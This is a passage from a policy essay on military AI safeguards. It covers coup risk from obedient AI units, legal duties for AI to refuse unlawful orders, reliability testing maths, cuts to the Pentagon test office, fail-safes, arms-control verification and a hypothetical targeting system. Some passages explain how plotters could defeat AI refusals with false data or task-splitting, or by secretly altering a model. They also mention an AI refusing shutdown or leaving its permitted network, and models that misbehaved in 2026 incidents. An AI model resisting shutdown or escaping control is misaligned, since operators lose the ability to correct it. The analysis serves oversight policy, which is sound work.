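Automation could weaken this check. Suppose a leader who has lost an election needs 20 unit commanders to help him stay in power, and each has an 80 percent chance of obeying, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 percent. If AI systems that always obey replace 15 of the commanders, only five people can refuse, and the chance rises to 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

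If all 15 systems run on a single model that has a 90 percent chance of refusing the order, the chance of success falls back to about 3 percent. But copies of one model are likely to make the same choice, so anyone who secretly altered the model could make all 15 comply at once. Human commanders are not fully independent either, since they watch each other and tend to join whichever side seems to be winning.

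Other checks would remain. The US Constitution bars Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time, and courts can declare orders unlawful. But these checks are slow, and drones the army already owns would still work. The people who arm, charge, repair and transport the drones could act faster by refusing to work. A plotter would still need their help, but might have to persuade a few hundred technicians instead of many thousands of soldiers.

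The United States has about 1.3 million people on active duty, and people still fly most military drones, so an AI-assisted coup there looks unlikely with today's forces. The risk could be greater in a country with weak courts, where the chance that the army will refuse orders may be one of the few restraints on its leader. The risk would also grow if a leader's staff began sending orders to autonomous units without going through officers, or if one office gained sole power to change a model's instructions.

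AI could also make coups harder. Armies carry out many coups, and generals who wanted to overthrow an elected government would have trouble using weapons that obeyed only lawful orders.

### Whether any rule requires AI to refuse

US soldiers must refuse clearly illegal orders. A former military lawyer wrote in the Deccan Herald about telling thousands of soldiers that they had both a right and an obligation to do so. No public US rule or treaty requires military AI to refuse such orders. Directive 3000.09 requires people to follow the law of war. NSPM-11 requires AI systems to comply with the law and defines the chain of command as serving a "lawful objective", but it doesn't require a system to refuse an illegal order from an authorised user.

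Legal writing has mostly treated refusing unlawful orders as a human duty. In *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, Walker-Munro asks when military personnel must disobey orders that involve autonomous systems. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard go further and ask whether a robot should itself refuse a manifestly unlawful order.

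In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain that the gap exists because the law places duties on persons, and an AI agent is not a person. They use a hypothetical from Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in which a president orders Navy commandos to kill a political rival. Human commandos would have a legal duty to refuse and could face prosecution if they obeyed. AI agents trained only for loyalty, which O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan call "AI henchmen", would not fear punishment.

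*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving AI agents legal duties without legal rights. Congress could then fund AI agents for government use only if agencies showed, before deployment, that the agents would refuse to break certain core laws. The proposal focuses on domestic powers such as surveillance and law enforcement, which anyone attempting a coup would probably need.

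Existing models can refuse some unlawful requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, who gave eight models 322 prompts designed to elicit violations of the law of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90 percent of the time, and the best refused more than 98 percent. A model that refused 98 percent would still comply with about six prompts. The paper also warns that refusals may fail against determined users or in highly autonomous systems.

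A coup order would be harder to recognise than these prompts. Plotters could tell the system that terrorists had seized the parliament and order it to block the doors. A soldier at the scene could see that the people inside were legislators, but the system might have only the data the plotters gave it. The plotters could also split the plan into harmless-looking tasks, so that one agent moved trucks, another restricted phone service and a third guarded a building. No single agent would have enough information to detect the coup and refuse its task.

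There are also good reasons not to want weapons that refuse orders. A model could mistake a lawful order for an unlawful one while troops were under fire, and an enemy could deliberately trigger refusals, for example by painting hospital markings on an ammunition store. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that it is unclear how strictly AI agents should follow uncertain law, and whether a mandate would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch.

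Some of this conflict disappears if refusal means only that the system declines to act and refers the order to another officer. An AI system that will not fire on a crowd can still let its operators switch it off. If a system could also refuse to shut down, its operators would lose control of it whenever its judgement was wrong.

### The case for doubting both dangers

Most military AI is too narrow to escape anyone's control for long or to help run a coup. Software that guides a munition toward a tank can't make political plans or copy itself to another network. If it fails, the munition misses or hits the wrong target. Weapons testers already know how to study such failures.

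Military command also has many layers. Units answer to different headquarters, and people load weapons and control access to ammunition. Nuclear orders pass through even more people. A model that pursued the wrong aim would have to get past several of these barriers to cause a catastrophe, and a human plotter would face most of them too. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the military did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fortune (2026).

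Sceptics can also point out that the 2026 incidents happened under unusual conditions. The companies had told the models to hack, given some of them tasks that may have been impossible, and removed protections that greatly reduce such behaviour. A competent military unit could avoid all these conditions in most of its work.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, call "existential" AI risks speculative and describe AI as a decision-support or automation function, not itself a weapon. They argue that AI companies use these risks and talk of an arms race to replace established safety engineering with their own weaker standards. On this view, fear of a future takeover could make armed forces less safe now by rushing them into using unreliable software.

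This case is convincing for most of the software that armed forces use today. It is weaker for cyber agents and for frontier models connected to many military systems, because these are designed for a wide range of tasks and can carry out long plans. Layers of command offer less protection if they all rely on the same model or the same data. Parnell's statement describes what the Pentagon wants, but US policy still permits fully autonomous weapons.

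The safety thresholds that sceptics favour would help against loss of control even if they are right that the larger fears are speculative. The Pentagon's existing safety standard, MIL-STD-882, requires engineers to eliminate hazards where possible and minimise the rest, and it defines thresholds for acceptable risk. Khlaaf and Myers West want military AI to meet established thresholds of this kind, and they reject average human performance as a substitute because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. An engineer applying such a standard could reject an agent because its developers couldn't show how often it left its permitted network or how quickly its operators could stop it, even if the engineer didn't believe in an AI takeover.

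## Choosing safeguards and testing whether they work

One safeguard is to test an AI system before fielding it. For example, an engineer might reject an AI agent because nobody can show how quickly operators could stop it. Governments can also extend an existing rule, ban a use, limit a system's speed or authority, or agree on limits with a rival. These safeguards suit different failures, and any of them can become paperwork that doesn't reduce the risk.

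| Safeguard | Failure it addresses best | Main cost | How it can become a formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen an existing rule | A risky system that nobody senior has examined | Reviewers' time, across many more systems | Officials approve whole families of software at once |
| Forbid a use | An error that nobody could reverse | Losing the use even where it would help | A person signs what the software has in effect decided |
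| Require tests before fielding | Faults that show up in realistic use | Money and delay | Testers choose easy conditions |
| Limit speed or authority | Errors that multiply before anyone notices | Missed targets and slower defences | Commanders lift the limit in a crisis |
| Agree limits with a rival | Forces that misread or provoke each other | Some freedom of action, and some secrets | Nobody answers the hotline |

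Congress has mostly turned to human control as a safeguard. Nearly all of the six Senate bills compared in Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) require some form of it, but none specifies how much time or information the person in control needs.

### Widening the rules on decision support

The House's defence bill would partly carry out Rosen and Anderson-Samways's proposal to extend Directive 3000.09 to software that recommends targets. According to Just Security, the bill would make the Pentagon update the directive to cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. That would close the gap in scope, but the Pentagon would still write most of the requirements itself.

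The Senate committee's text is more specific, but it largely follows a bill whose exemptions narrow its broad coverage, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). The bill applies to "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, but exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". A Pentagon lawyer could argue that this exemption covers targeting software at a headquarters. The bill also exempts unarmed platforms, so a drone that trails missile submarines would still escape review.

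The bill puts an AI capability in its higher risk tier if it uses certain private data or if its failure would severely affect the mission. A planning tool that did its job well but alarmed a nuclear rival would not clearly qualify. Adding escalation risk to the criteria would be an easy improvement.

Wider coverage also means more reviews. If the Pentagon had 200 targeting tools and updated each four times a year, officials could face 800 decisions a year about whether to review a tool again. They would be tempted to call most updates "substantially similar", because the bill treats such updates as already verified. A verification lasts three years. The bill has a separate rule on retesting after changes, but the test office's director decides how much retesting to require.

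*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* proposes sorting systems by how they behave. A system would get extra oversight if it met both of these conditions:

- It depends on machine learning that brings AI-specific risks, such as misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably or getting worse in unfamiliar places.
- Its machine learning contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force, with some degree of autonomy, whether or not a person oversees it.

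This is a better trigger for scrutiny than whether a system counts as a weapon, because it covers a targeting program or a model that advises commanders. It would probably still not cover the submarine tracker, which doesn't advise anyone on lethal force. It also only identifies which systems need scrutiny, so someone would still have to set the standard those systems must meet.

A more concrete proposal, in a bipartisan House bill, would require commanders to check AI-generated targets against a source that doesn't use AI for five years, with an exemption for missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This addresses errors that software and reviewers share, but only if the other source is separate. The old intelligence file on the school in Minab was not produced by AI, so it could have met this requirement. A requirement for recent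 evidence from a different sensor or agency would be harder to meet with an outdated database.

### Forbidding a use

In *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), Senator Slotkin's office calls some command decisions "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide". A ban makes most sense where a single failure would be catastrophic and no feasible test could show that the risk is low enough. The decision to launch nuclear weapons meets both conditions, and banning its automation has little downside because no government has announced plans to automate it. Banning AI from nuclear warning altogether would have a larger downside, since it would also rule out software used only to flag possible false alarms.

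Bans also tend to cover only the last step, after software has chosen the evidence and the options. Just Security points out that the proposed bans would not cover most military AI likely to affect civilians, including tools for developing targets.

LawAI, a legal research group, suggests banning the use of AI in each listed high-risk area until the president submits a detailed plan, including guardrails, and Congress approves it. Under the Coons-Reed bill, a weapon that nobody continuously monitors is exempt if the defence secretary reviews it and finds it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, unless a congressional defence committee objects within 30 days. LawAI's version is stronger because the ban stays in place if a busy committee does nothing. Neither safeguard would help much if Congress had only the Pentagon's own description of a secret system.

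### What a test can show

According to a memo quoted in Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026), Coons and Reed want human oversight and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". The value of these safeguards depends on what the threshold is and how to tell whether a system has reached it.

Suppose a system has the same chance *p* of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below some limit, testers need enough trials that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 5 percent chance of passing:

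(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3 / *p*

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Time at ten live trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 1 month |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 8 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 82 years |

If one failure occurs, testers need about 47,000 trials in total to support the 1-in-10,000 claim. Even a system that fails once in 20,000 uses, half the allowed rate, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. Programme managers will therefore have strong reasons to explain a failure away or ask for a lower standard.

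Simulation makes it easy to run many trials, but the runs are not always independent. If engineers run 300 scenarios 100 times each, and failure depends almost entirely on the scenario, the 30,000 runs provide little more evidence than 300 trials would. That supports a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100.

The trials must also resemble wartime conditions. Just Security recounts that in early tests, Maven's software correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. Engineers call this brittleness, a sharp drop in performance when conditions differ from the training data. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* adds that repeatedly tuning a system at one test site can make it perform worse elsewhere, even in environments included in its training data.

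A system might fail once in 100,000 uses in clear conditions and once in 100 under jamming. If all 30,000 trials take place in clear conditions, it has a 74 percent chance of passing with no failures. But if a tenth of its wartime uses happen under jamming, it will fail about once in 1,000 uses overall, ten times the limit of one in 10,000 that it seemed to meet.

Rare faults are more dangerous in war because an enemy can look for them and make them common. If one paint pattern in 10,000 makes a vision model mistake an army truck for a bus, an enemy who finds that pattern can paint it on every truck. Testers therefore also need to attack the system themselves (red-teaming). The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends red-teaming before deployment, standard safety thresholds at purchase, and further benchmarks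 throughout a model's life. Red-teaming cannot prove that a failure is rare, but it can find a serious one for far less money than running 30,000 trials.

Slotkin's bill sets an easier standard for waiving its limits on autonomous weapons. The system's error rate must be no higher than that of trained human operators. Testing this is practical for common errors. If software got 10 percent of images wrong and analysts got 16 percent wrong, testing each on about 500 images would usually reveal the difference. The standard doesn't work for a mistake that might start a nuclear war, because nobody has measured how often people make such mistakes either.

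### Who would run the tests

Congress created the Pentagon's independent operational test office in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun did badly in tests. The armed services run most tests themselves, and the office checks whether those tests are realistic and reports the results to the defence secretary and Congress.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. He said it did redundant work that slowed the delivery of good weapons to the forces, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. Figures in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) by GAO, the agency that audits the government for Congress, add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The cyber team got back nearly all its posts, but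 the land warfare team went from 19 to 5. The number of weapon programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173.

GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but left staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programmes. A letter to Hegseth from Senator Warren's office (2026), which gives a higher starting figure of 126 posts, adds further details from the audit. The testing office lost its contractor support, and its staff had no access to the central test data for about two months. In February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one fast-track route, and GAO noted concerns that the services might be using such routes to avoid operational testing. By the end of July, the testing office's unclassified annual reports were no longer on its website.

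On top of this, the Pentagon has requested a two-thirds cut to the office's budget, while the Senate text would make the same office responsible for checking that AI systems work against enemies who adapt, according to the Arms Control Association. The Coons-Reed bill would close the fast-track loophole by applying this duty however the Pentagon bought a system. But it would also add much more work, and an office without enough staff could do little more than approve the services' own results.

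### Fail-safes, speed limits and incident reports

The Senate committee's fail-safe requirement is meant to let people take manual control of a system in trouble. The committee took much of its language from Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which calls for manual control when a system is "degraded, jammed, spoofed", but only "to the maximum extent practicable".

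Because jamming can cut the link needed for manual control, a distant drone needs a fail-safe it can carry out by itself, such as holding fire and leaving the area. The right behaviour depends on the location, since a drone that flies straight home when it loses contact might cross a rival's missile base on the way. Testers should cut the link without warning and watch what the drone does. They should also measure how long a stop order takes to work, because one that takes 90 seconds would be too late in an exchange of fire that lasts 60.

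A simpler safeguard is a minimum time for human decisions, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation recommends in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026). If reviewers had to spend at least 10 minutes on each target, five teams working round the clock could approve at most 720 a day, far fewer than the number of strikes on Iran on the first day. Some mobile targets would escape, and missile defences would need an exemption. The limit would also fail if reviewers waited out the 10 minutes without checking the target, so an overseer should give them some deliberately wrong targets and count how many they catch.

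The Senate committee's incident repository could catch faults that are too rare to appear in tests. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses should appear about three times in 30,000 wartime uses, and testers can turn each report into a new test. The House Armed Services Committee included a similar reporting programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities in its bill. Both measures are inexpensive, but they can't help with a system whose first serious failure is a catastrophe.

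However, people must be willing to report near misses. In US civil aviation, NASA has collected confidential safety reports since 1976, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation get some protection from penalties. A military repository would need similar protections, because an officer who reports a near miss may be admitting a mistake. If a unit handled 10,000 recommendations and reported no near misses, people were probably not reporting them.

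The repository should also record human failures. Just Security found that few of the bills specifically require reports of civilian harm or of operators relying too much on AI. If officers at other headquarters had overridden warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike, a record of those cases might have revealed the habit before it led to deaths.

### Why software is harder to verify than missiles

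All these measures restrain only one side. Limits that a rival also accepts could do more, if each side can tell whether the other is keeping them.

Arms control inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads.

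No such instrument exists for AI. Even if inspectors could read a drone's software, its owner could change it an hour after they left. Fujimoto and Benz note that research on how neural networks reach their answers is not yet good enough to give evidence that experts everywhere would accept. A full inspection would also show a rival where the software is weak. And private companies lead AI development, which moves much faster than treaty negotiations.

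States could still check several things around the software:

| What to check | How | What a cheat could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | Satellites and patrols count drone carriers and watch agreed keep-out areas | The software on board, and small drones in ordinary trucks |
| Procedures | Observers attend exercises and see what drones do when they lose contact | Different settings for war |
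| Incidents | Both sides compare logs after a collision or shooting | Logs that were false from the start |
| Computing hardware | Inspectors visit large data centres and audit sales of advanced chips | Finished models, and small ones that run on cheap chips |

Each side could make its logs harder to alter undetected by sending the other a short code calculated from each day's records. It would keep the records themselves secret unless an incident occurred. If it then handed over edited records, they would not match the code.

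Hardware checks are a good way to verify a limit on training frontier models, because that training takes large, visible data centres, but they are almost useless for a drone's guidance software. For most weapons, an agreement about where machines go and what they can be seen doing would be easier to verify than one about what their software can do.

### Incidents at sea and hotlines

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 is the best precedent for such rules. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had harassed each other for years, and some had collided. Under the agreement, ships watching the other side's vessels had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision, and crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at them. The two navies also met regularly to review incidents. In *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), Sean Lynn-Jones concluded that serious incidents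 had become less common.

The agreement did not limit either side's fleet, and a captain could see a violation as it happened, so neither side needed inspectors. A version for drones could work the same way. It could forbid armed drones from approaching crewed warships, require drones to send a signal identifying their owner, and ban mock attacks meant to provoke a rival's defences. The 1972 text set no fixed minimum distance and left captains to judge what was safe. A drone version would have to specify a distance, or a rule that engineers can turn into one, for the software to follow.

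Such an agreement helps prevent accidents and recklessness but is much less effective against deliberate pressure. In February 1988, Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the Soviet Union disputed the warships' right to be there. The United States and China have had a maritime consultation agreement since 1998, and in 2014 both accepted a voluntary code for unplanned encounters, but dangerous encounters have continued.

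Hotlines help governments respond after an incident. During the Cuban missile crisis, one long message from Khrushchev took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy, and the two governments set up a direct link the following year. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the US ship *Liberty*, Washington used the link to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help the ship. A government whose autonomous forces moved unexpectedly would need to give the same kind of explanation.

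A hotline can't stop a two-minute exchange between drone boats, and it only works if somebody answers. American officials struggled for hours to reach their Chinese counterparts after a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001. In 2023 China's defence minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The message also has to reach the right people. Norway gave Russia advance notice of a research rocket in 1995, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crew, and the alarm went all the way to President Yeltsin. Regular timed drills would show whether a line works before anyone depends on it.

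### Whether restraint helps rivals

The main argument against most of these safeguards is that a rival may not adopt them. If one army waits years for tests while its opponent learns in combat, the careful army could lose. Ukraine's experience supports this for cheap drones. Jamming changes quickly there, so a drone that passed a perfect test last year may be useless now, while crews find out within days what works.

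The US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo is also good evidence that unreliable weapons weaken the military that owns them. Before the Second World War, the navy hardly ever tested the torpedo with a live warhead, partly to save money. In combat, the torpedoes ran too deep and often failed to explode, and the navy did not fix the main faults until late 1943. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argues that the 2025 cuts to the military's testing office, which were supposed to save $300 million, will lead to faulty weapons that waste far more money than that and endanger the troops who use them.

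Whether testing gives an army more working weapons depends largely on how much it improves them. Suppose an army can afford 1,000 untested drones, of which 60 percent work under jamming, so it has 600 useful ones. If it spends a fifth of the money on testing, it can buy only 800. It then has more useful drones than before if testing raises the share that work to 80 percent (640 drones), but fewer if the share rises only to 70 percent (560). The army could measure the improvement through exercises under jamming, or from records of how the same weapon performed before and after testers found its faults.

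The claim that speed wins wars needs evidence too. Fast targeting in Iran did not bring a quick victory. A better test would be an exercise comparing two similar staffs, only one of which has to check every AI recommendation. Judges would count battles won as well as targets hit. Intelligence on how well a rival's systems work would also help, since a large drone fleet seen at a parade may be as unreliable as the Mark 14 torpedo.

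The case for moving fast is strongest where failures are small, frequent and easy to see. It is weak for nuclear warning or strikes near nuclear forces, where a military can't learn by trial and error. In either case, some safeguards, such as incident repositories and hotline drills, give a rival almost no advantage because they don't slow any weapon down.

### Assessing one system

Lantern is a hypothetical but realistic decision-support system. It searches satellite and radar images for a nuclear-armed rival's mobile missile launchers, labels each one conventional or nuclear, and recommends strikes on the conventional ones. Two officers at a US headquarters must approve every strike. In trials, Lantern made 3,000 recommendations without mistaking a nuclear launcher for a conventional one. Headquarters expects about 400 recommendations in the first week of a war.

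Existing rules only partly cover this case. Directive 3000.09 apparently doesn't apply, because Lantern is not part of a weapon. The 2026 targeting doctrine does apply, but the Pentagon can change it on its own. The law of war governs every strike, but a nuclear launcher is a military target, so hitting one by mistake might not break any law. No public rule requires commanders to forbid strikes near nuclear units, although they are free to do so and a prudent commander would.

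**How can it fail?** The trials took place in summer against uncovered launchers, so they support the claim that Lantern mislabels fewer than 1 in 1,000 only in similar conditions. In a war, the rival would use nets and decoys. The two officers would look at the same images as Lantern and might make the same mistake. Even if every label were right, the rival might take the loss of 100 conventional launchers as the start of a hunt for all its launchers.

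**What steps lead to catastrophe?** Lantern mislabels a nuclear launcher, the officers approve the strike, and it destroys the launcher. The rival's leaders conclude that their retaliatory force is under attack and decide to use it before they lose it. The table uses invented figures for the first part of this chain to show which safeguards matter most. Each row after the first keeps the changes from the rows above it.

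| Assumptions, for 400 recommendations | Nuclear launchers hit, on average | Chance of hitting at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Lantern mislabels 1 in 1,000, and the officers catch half | 0.2 | 18% |
| Nets and decoys raise mislabelling to 1 in 100 | 2 | 87% |
| A check with a different sensor catches 90% of what the officers miss | 0.2 | 18% |
| Commanders rule out areas where nuclear units operate, which removes 90% of the remaining errors | 0.02 | 2% |

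Nobody can calculate how the rival's leaders would react to a hit on its nuclear units, but headquarters can still see why it should avoid one. Excluding areas from attack would let conventional launchers there survive, and they could fire at American airfields. The exclusions also depend on up-to-date intelligence about where the nuclear units are.

Three signs would warn of this failure: labels that flip between one image and the next, frequent disagreement between the two sensors, and officers who almost never reject a recommendation. The head of the targeting team would see these signs first but is also under pressure to produce targets, so someone outside the team should see the same data and have the power to suspend Lantern.

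On this evidence, headquarters could use Lantern now to find and count launchers, but should not yet let it recommend strikes. Headquarters could allow recommendations outside the excluded areas once the second sensor is working and Lantern has passed trials with snow, nets and decoys. Testers will probably never run 30,000 realistic trials, because the rival has too few launchers and hides them differently in a war. The exclusion should therefore stay even if the new trials go well, and a commander should need the defence secretary's approval to lift it.
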